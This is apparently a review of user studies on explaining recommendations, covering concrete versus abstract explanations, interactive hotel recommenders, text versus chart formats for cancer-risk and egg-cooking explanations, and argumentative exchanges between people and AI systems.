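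The researchers then used 12 shorter stories and changed one detail at a time. In one story, a man crashed his car after drinking. The concrete explanation listed eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic, while the abstract one mentioned an excessive amount of alcohol. Across the stories, concrete explanations scored 77 on average and abstract ones 67. Irrelevant details lowered the ratings in this set of stories but not in a later set.

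People stopped preferring detailed explanations when the detail hid the cause. For example, "ethyl chloride" means little to most readers as an explanation for a warehouse fire, but "highly flammable" material makes the cause obvious. In 12 stories of this kind, abstract explanations scored 82.5 and concrete ones 68.

These results suggest that the conversation may have been less popular because its first answer mentions only actors in general, whereas the text names Hepburn and *My Fair Lady* immediately. They also suggest that users would gain little from seeing more of the system's constants. Unlike five stars for Audrey Hepburn, a type importance of 0.5 would mean little to most people.

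They also show why a preference for more information is weak evidence that the information helps. People who do not mind irrelevant facts about a landslide may also like seeing a favourite actor in an explanation even when the actor hardly affected the prediction, which could often happen with the settings from the Netflix tests. A user might then like the explanation but correct the wrong thing.

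The psychologists found a similar preference for explanations with several causes. In one experiment, they asked why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. People tended to rate a combined answer above the separate ones. In five later experiments, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, found that this preference depends partly on whether an explanation describes how its causes work. A longer table of actors and genres may therefore add less than a chain that shows how the system arrived at one of them.

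People probably also want only a limited amount of explanation. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* responds to the psychologists' earlier work by proposing that people look for explanations roughly as complex as the thing explained. A film recommendation is fairly simple, so three reasons may be enough for most people.

The kind of explanation people want may also depend on how they plan to use it. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that an insurance agent investigating a car crash might want every detail, while a policy maker trying to prevent other crashes might prefer a general cause. They did not test this idea, but it matters for a recommender that users can correct. Someone who only wants to know why the system suggested *Breakfast at Tiffany's* is like the agent, and may prefer an explanation that mentions Hepburn and *My Fair Lady*. Someone who wants better suggestions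 in future is more like the policy maker, and may find it most useful to learn that the system gives too much weight to actors in general.

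## Later user studies of format and interaction

The film studies found that people differed over which format they preferred and that a conversation had no clear advantage over a fixed text. Later experiments bear on both results. The closest comparison comes from Diana Hernandez-Bocanegra and Jürgen Ziegler at the University of Duisburg-Essen, who built a hotel recommender that also presents its reasons as arguments. Their results favour interaction more than those of the film study.

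### Interactive explanations for hotels

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, took the arguments in their explanations from TripAdvisor reviews. Software sorted the sentences by topic, such as room or location, and by whether they were positive or negative. The explanations gave the percentages of positive and negative comments on each topic, so users saw reasons against a hotel as well as for it.

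The 170 participants, all US workers on Mechanical Turk, listed the five hotel features that mattered most to them. They then imagined a holiday and chose one of 30 recommended hotels. Everyone could click "More on why recommended" to see the percentages, which appeared as a table, a bar chart or text depending on the group. Half the participants could also look up more features, ask what guests had reported about one of them, and read comments on a narrower point.

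| Average rating out of 5 | Low interactivity | High interactivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanations | 3.92 | 4.17 | .002 |
| Help in making a good choice | 3.91 | 4.11 | .047 |
| Trust in the system | 3.86 | 4.05 | .033 |
| Understanding why the system recommended the hotels | 4.02 | 4.08 | not significant |

The gain in explanation quality is the best-supported result, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The gain in trust is smaller and closer to the significance threshold. All four measures are based on participants' opinions, and the one closest to measuring understanding barely changed. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler did not test whether participants could correctly explain how the system worked.

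Only 48% of the people given the extra options used any of them. About half of those who saw a table or bar chart asked what guests had reported, but only 4% of those who saw text did, which Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler attributed partly to poor labelling. The two researchers did not compare the ratings of people who used the options with those of people who ignored them, so reading more may have raised the ratings, or people may just have liked having the choice.

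Of the differences from the film study that could explain the better result, the most important is probably content. In the film study, the text and the conversation contained the same reasons, whereas the more interactive hotel explanations gave access to guests' comments that the basic ones left out. About a quarter of the people with the basic version wrote suggestions about the missing information, even though they could read the full reviews elsewhere on the site. The hotel result may therefore reflect a general preference for more information, which the 2021 film studies also found.

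The order of the information differed too. A hotel user saw the whole summary first and could then ask for details. A film user at first learned only that the system had based its recommendation on the actors, and had to ask again to find out which actor.

The two systems also explained different things. The film conversation was mostly about how the system had worked out the user's own tastes. Hernandez Bocanegra's doctoral thesis, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews* (2022), describes two earlier hotel studies, with 150 and 35 people, that tried adding this kind of information. Only a minority found it useful, and explanations were easier to understand without it. Most people found the summary of guests' opinions useful.

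Users in the film study were disputing a prediction and could correct it. Users in the hotel study were gathering information before making a choice, and their clicks did not change which hotels the system recommended. The hotel study is good evidence that people like to explore an explanation, but it did not test what happens when they can correct one.

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2023), in *Explaining Recommendations through Conversations*, then compared clicking through an explanation with asking a chatbot. They expected the chatbot to do better because people could ask it a wider range of questions in their own words. According to Hernandez-Bocanegra's summary of the results from 162 people, more interactivity improved the ratings with both interfaces, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the two overall. They differed only when she accounted for users' characteristics,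 such as their familiarity with charts.

This fits the film study fairly well. People seem to care more about being able to get more information than about getting it through a conversation. But the chatbot was limited by current standards. When 298 people tried an earlier version of the question-answering system, it produced an answer a little over 80% of the time. A chatbot that could answer nearly every question might have done better against the buttons.

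### Text or charts

The hotel study found no overall effect of presentation, with average ratings of explanation quality of 3.98 for text, 4.10 for tables and 4.07 for bar charts. Rago and Toni, working with psychologists and doctors, found a larger effect of format when they moved from films to medicine.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They used two methods of showing how much each fact about a patient contributed to the estimate:

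- **Occlusion-1** resets one fact to a healthy baseline value, leaves the others alone and reports how far the risk changes.
- **SHAP** averages the effect of such a change over many combinations of the other facts.

Neither method builds a graph of arguments, and participants could not reply to the explanations. The study is therefore evidence about format in general, not about argumentation or interaction.

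One invented patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The Occlusion-1 text stated that difficulty swallowing had increased this risk by 30.8% and her age by 28.7%, and it gave similar figures for the rest of the six most important facts. These figures are easy to read but can mislead. They add up to about 108% because the method calculates each one as if her other risk factors stayed in place.

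The final samples were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each person saw two SHAP charts and two Occlusion-1 explanations, which were charts for half the participants and text for the rest. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation. The table gives the estimated differences in points.

| Comparison | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 text above SHAP chart | 0.80 (p = .001) | 0.67 (p = .008) |
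| Occlusion-1 chart above SHAP chart | 0.04 (p = .847) | 0.51 (p = .088) |
| Occlusion-1 text above Occlusion-1 chart | 1.06 (p = .030) | −0.09 (p = .841) |

Both groups found the text easier to understand than the SHAP chart, but the two differed in explanation method as well as format. The study had no text version of SHAP because Rago and colleagues could not see how to write a faithful one. In the last row, where only the format differs, the public found text easier but the other group did not.

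The evidence that charts suit medical students better than they suit the public is weak, because the 1.15-point gap between the two groups' results is only borderline significant (p is roughly .07, calculated from the published confidence intervals). The trust ratings are no clearer, since neither group showed a significant difference in trust between Occlusion-1 text and Occlusion-1 charts. The public did trust the text more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

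Rago and colleagues also tested participants' actual understanding by asking which of four descriptions fitted the percentages they had just seen. They found no evidence that people recognised the meaning of Occlusion-1 more often than that of SHAP. The odds of a correct answer were 1.14 times as high with Occlusion-1 as with SHAP for the public (p = .566) and 1.27 times as high for the students (p = .359). Only the students judging Occlusion-1 did reliably better than guessing.

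The test may have been too hard to reveal a difference, as the researchers acknowledge. It may also have underestimated how well people understood SHAP, because it marked as wrong the answer that a percentage is the portion of the predicted risk associated with that feature. That answer roughly describes SHAP, whose values add up to the gap between the patient's risk and the baseline. In both this study and the film study, people's own reports were a poor guide to what they had learned. Here, perceived understanding differed between explanations, while actual understanding apparently did not. In the film study, actual understanding improved but perceived understanding did not.

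Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured how well people could use an explanation. Their 213 participants adjusted the settings of an imaginary machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. An AI system recommended settings that were slightly wrong. Each person cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three more with a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text showing which settings to change, and had five attempts at each egg.

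The average success rate rose from 32% to 59% with explanations. People also felt they understood the system better, and their trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats did not differ significantly in success (p = .47), trust (p = .26) or perceived understanding.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone cooked without explanations first. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit this, but participants could still have become better at using the machine. The rules and the text also gave a range for each setting that needed changing, so the explanations were closer to hints than to reasons and were likely to help. The comparison of formats is sounder because all three groups did the tasks in the same order, but with 71 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference.

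Equal averages are compatible with the film studies' finding that tastes vary. If half of the participants cook better with a chart and half with text, the group given charts and the group given text will score the same on average. To detect these individual differences, researchers need to give each person several formats or measure the traits that might matter.

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler measured participants' traits in their 2021 hotel study. People who tend to decide intuitively seemed more satisfied with bar charts than with text (p = .023), and people who pay more attention to others' opinions seemed to find interactive explanations more persuasive (p = .023). Neither result met the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers had set to account for multiple tests. The later studies make it plausible that different formats suit different people, but they do not show that matching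 the format to the person improves understanding.

### A user who answers back

Users of the film recommender chose from a fixed set of replies, each of which changed one number. In Rago's later work, users can make their own arguments. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) starts with a machine and a person who disagree, for example about whether a film is worth recommending. Each has a private graph of arguments and gives every argument an initial weight. They take turns adding attacks or supports to a shared graph, and each assigns its own weights to the other's contributions. The exchange succeeds if they end up agreeing.

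A user who found the story of *Breakfast at Tiffany's* dull could add that as an attack, which the 2020 film recommender did not allow. The machine could respond with a reason to doubt the attack, or accept it and revise its own evaluation.

Rago and colleagues tested this on simulated agents, with no human participants. They generated random graphs, gave each agent 15 arguments and ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. The simulated person reduced the weight of the machine's arguments to imitate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. One kind of machine always put forward its strongest relevant argument, and another put forward the argument it estimated would most change the outcome.

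| Argument the machine chooses | Weight it gives the person's arguments | Disagreements resolved | Share of these resolved in the machine's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Strongest | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Strongest | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Most effective | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

More disagreements ended when the machine gave weight to the person's arguments, but mainly because the machine changed its position. Multiplying the last two columns shows that a machine using its strongest argument persuaded the person in only 11 to 15% of all runs, whatever weight it gave their replies. Choosing the most effective argument raised this to about 20%. Rago and colleagues reasonably conclude from the simulation that the strongest argument is not always the most persuasive. But the simulation has no correct answer for the agents to reach, so a high rate of agreement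 does not mean that they reached better conclusions.

It also leaves open whether people weigh arguments in a similar way. In 2024, Rago wrote that the advantages claimed for argumentative explanations "need to be validated in user studies", especially where interaction is concerned. He saw the exchanges as groundwork for finding out whether argument graphs can represent both human and machine reasoning.

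In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) studied people, but without a recommender or dialogue with an AI system. They gave participants a general rule, such as that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and a fact, such as that a certain person is worried. They then added that this person had no difficulty concentrating. People can resolve this inconsistency by giving up the fact or changing the rule.

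In the first experiment, 62 people explained the contradiction in their own words. Participants changed or dropped the rule in 83% of the answers that the researchers could classify, often by adding an exception, such as that some people cope well with worry. In the second, 60 people received an explanation of this kind from a supposedly trustworthy source, and they revised more than the bare fact in 86% of the classified answers. The explanation itself pointed to an exception to the rule, which makes this result less surprising.

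The third experiment, with another 60 people, replaced each general rule with several specific cases and counted the changes people made. In 67% of the classified answers, people changed more than they needed to. In the simplest problems, where one change was enough, they made 2.14 on average. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not assume people will make the smallest possible revision to their beliefs.

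If this carries over to films, the fixed replies may not express what users mean well. Someone who objects to Audrey Hepburn as a reason for a recommendation may like her in musicals but not in romances. The 2020 system can record this exception to a rule only as a lower rating for Hepburn in every film.

Language models could let users state such exceptions in their own words. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model turn text into a graph of arguments, each linked to its source passage. A separate program would then calculate which conclusions follow. In their medical example, the graph supports prescribing a drug because the drug treats the patient's condition. When a doctor adds a reason this patient should not take it, the program recalculates, and the recommendation may change.

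Prototypes with editable graphs exist, but the paper is a proposal and reports no user tests. The design also lacks an advantage of the film recommender, whose graph describes the averages that produce its predictions. In the proposed design, the language model writes the arguments, so the program can calculate correctly from a graph that misstates the evidence. The links to source passages would help users catch such errors, but only if users checked the passages.

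The proposal cites the healthcare study as showing that patients' and physicians' comprehension and trust are sensitive to format. This overstates the study, which tested members of the public and medical students and found differences in how well people felt they understood, but not in how well they actually understood. Vasileiou and colleagues are more careful about their own design, asking whether correcting a machine's arguments would take longer than working alone, whether the resulting decisions would contain fewer errors, how easily people could find and fix mistakes, and whether the work would take more or less mental effort.
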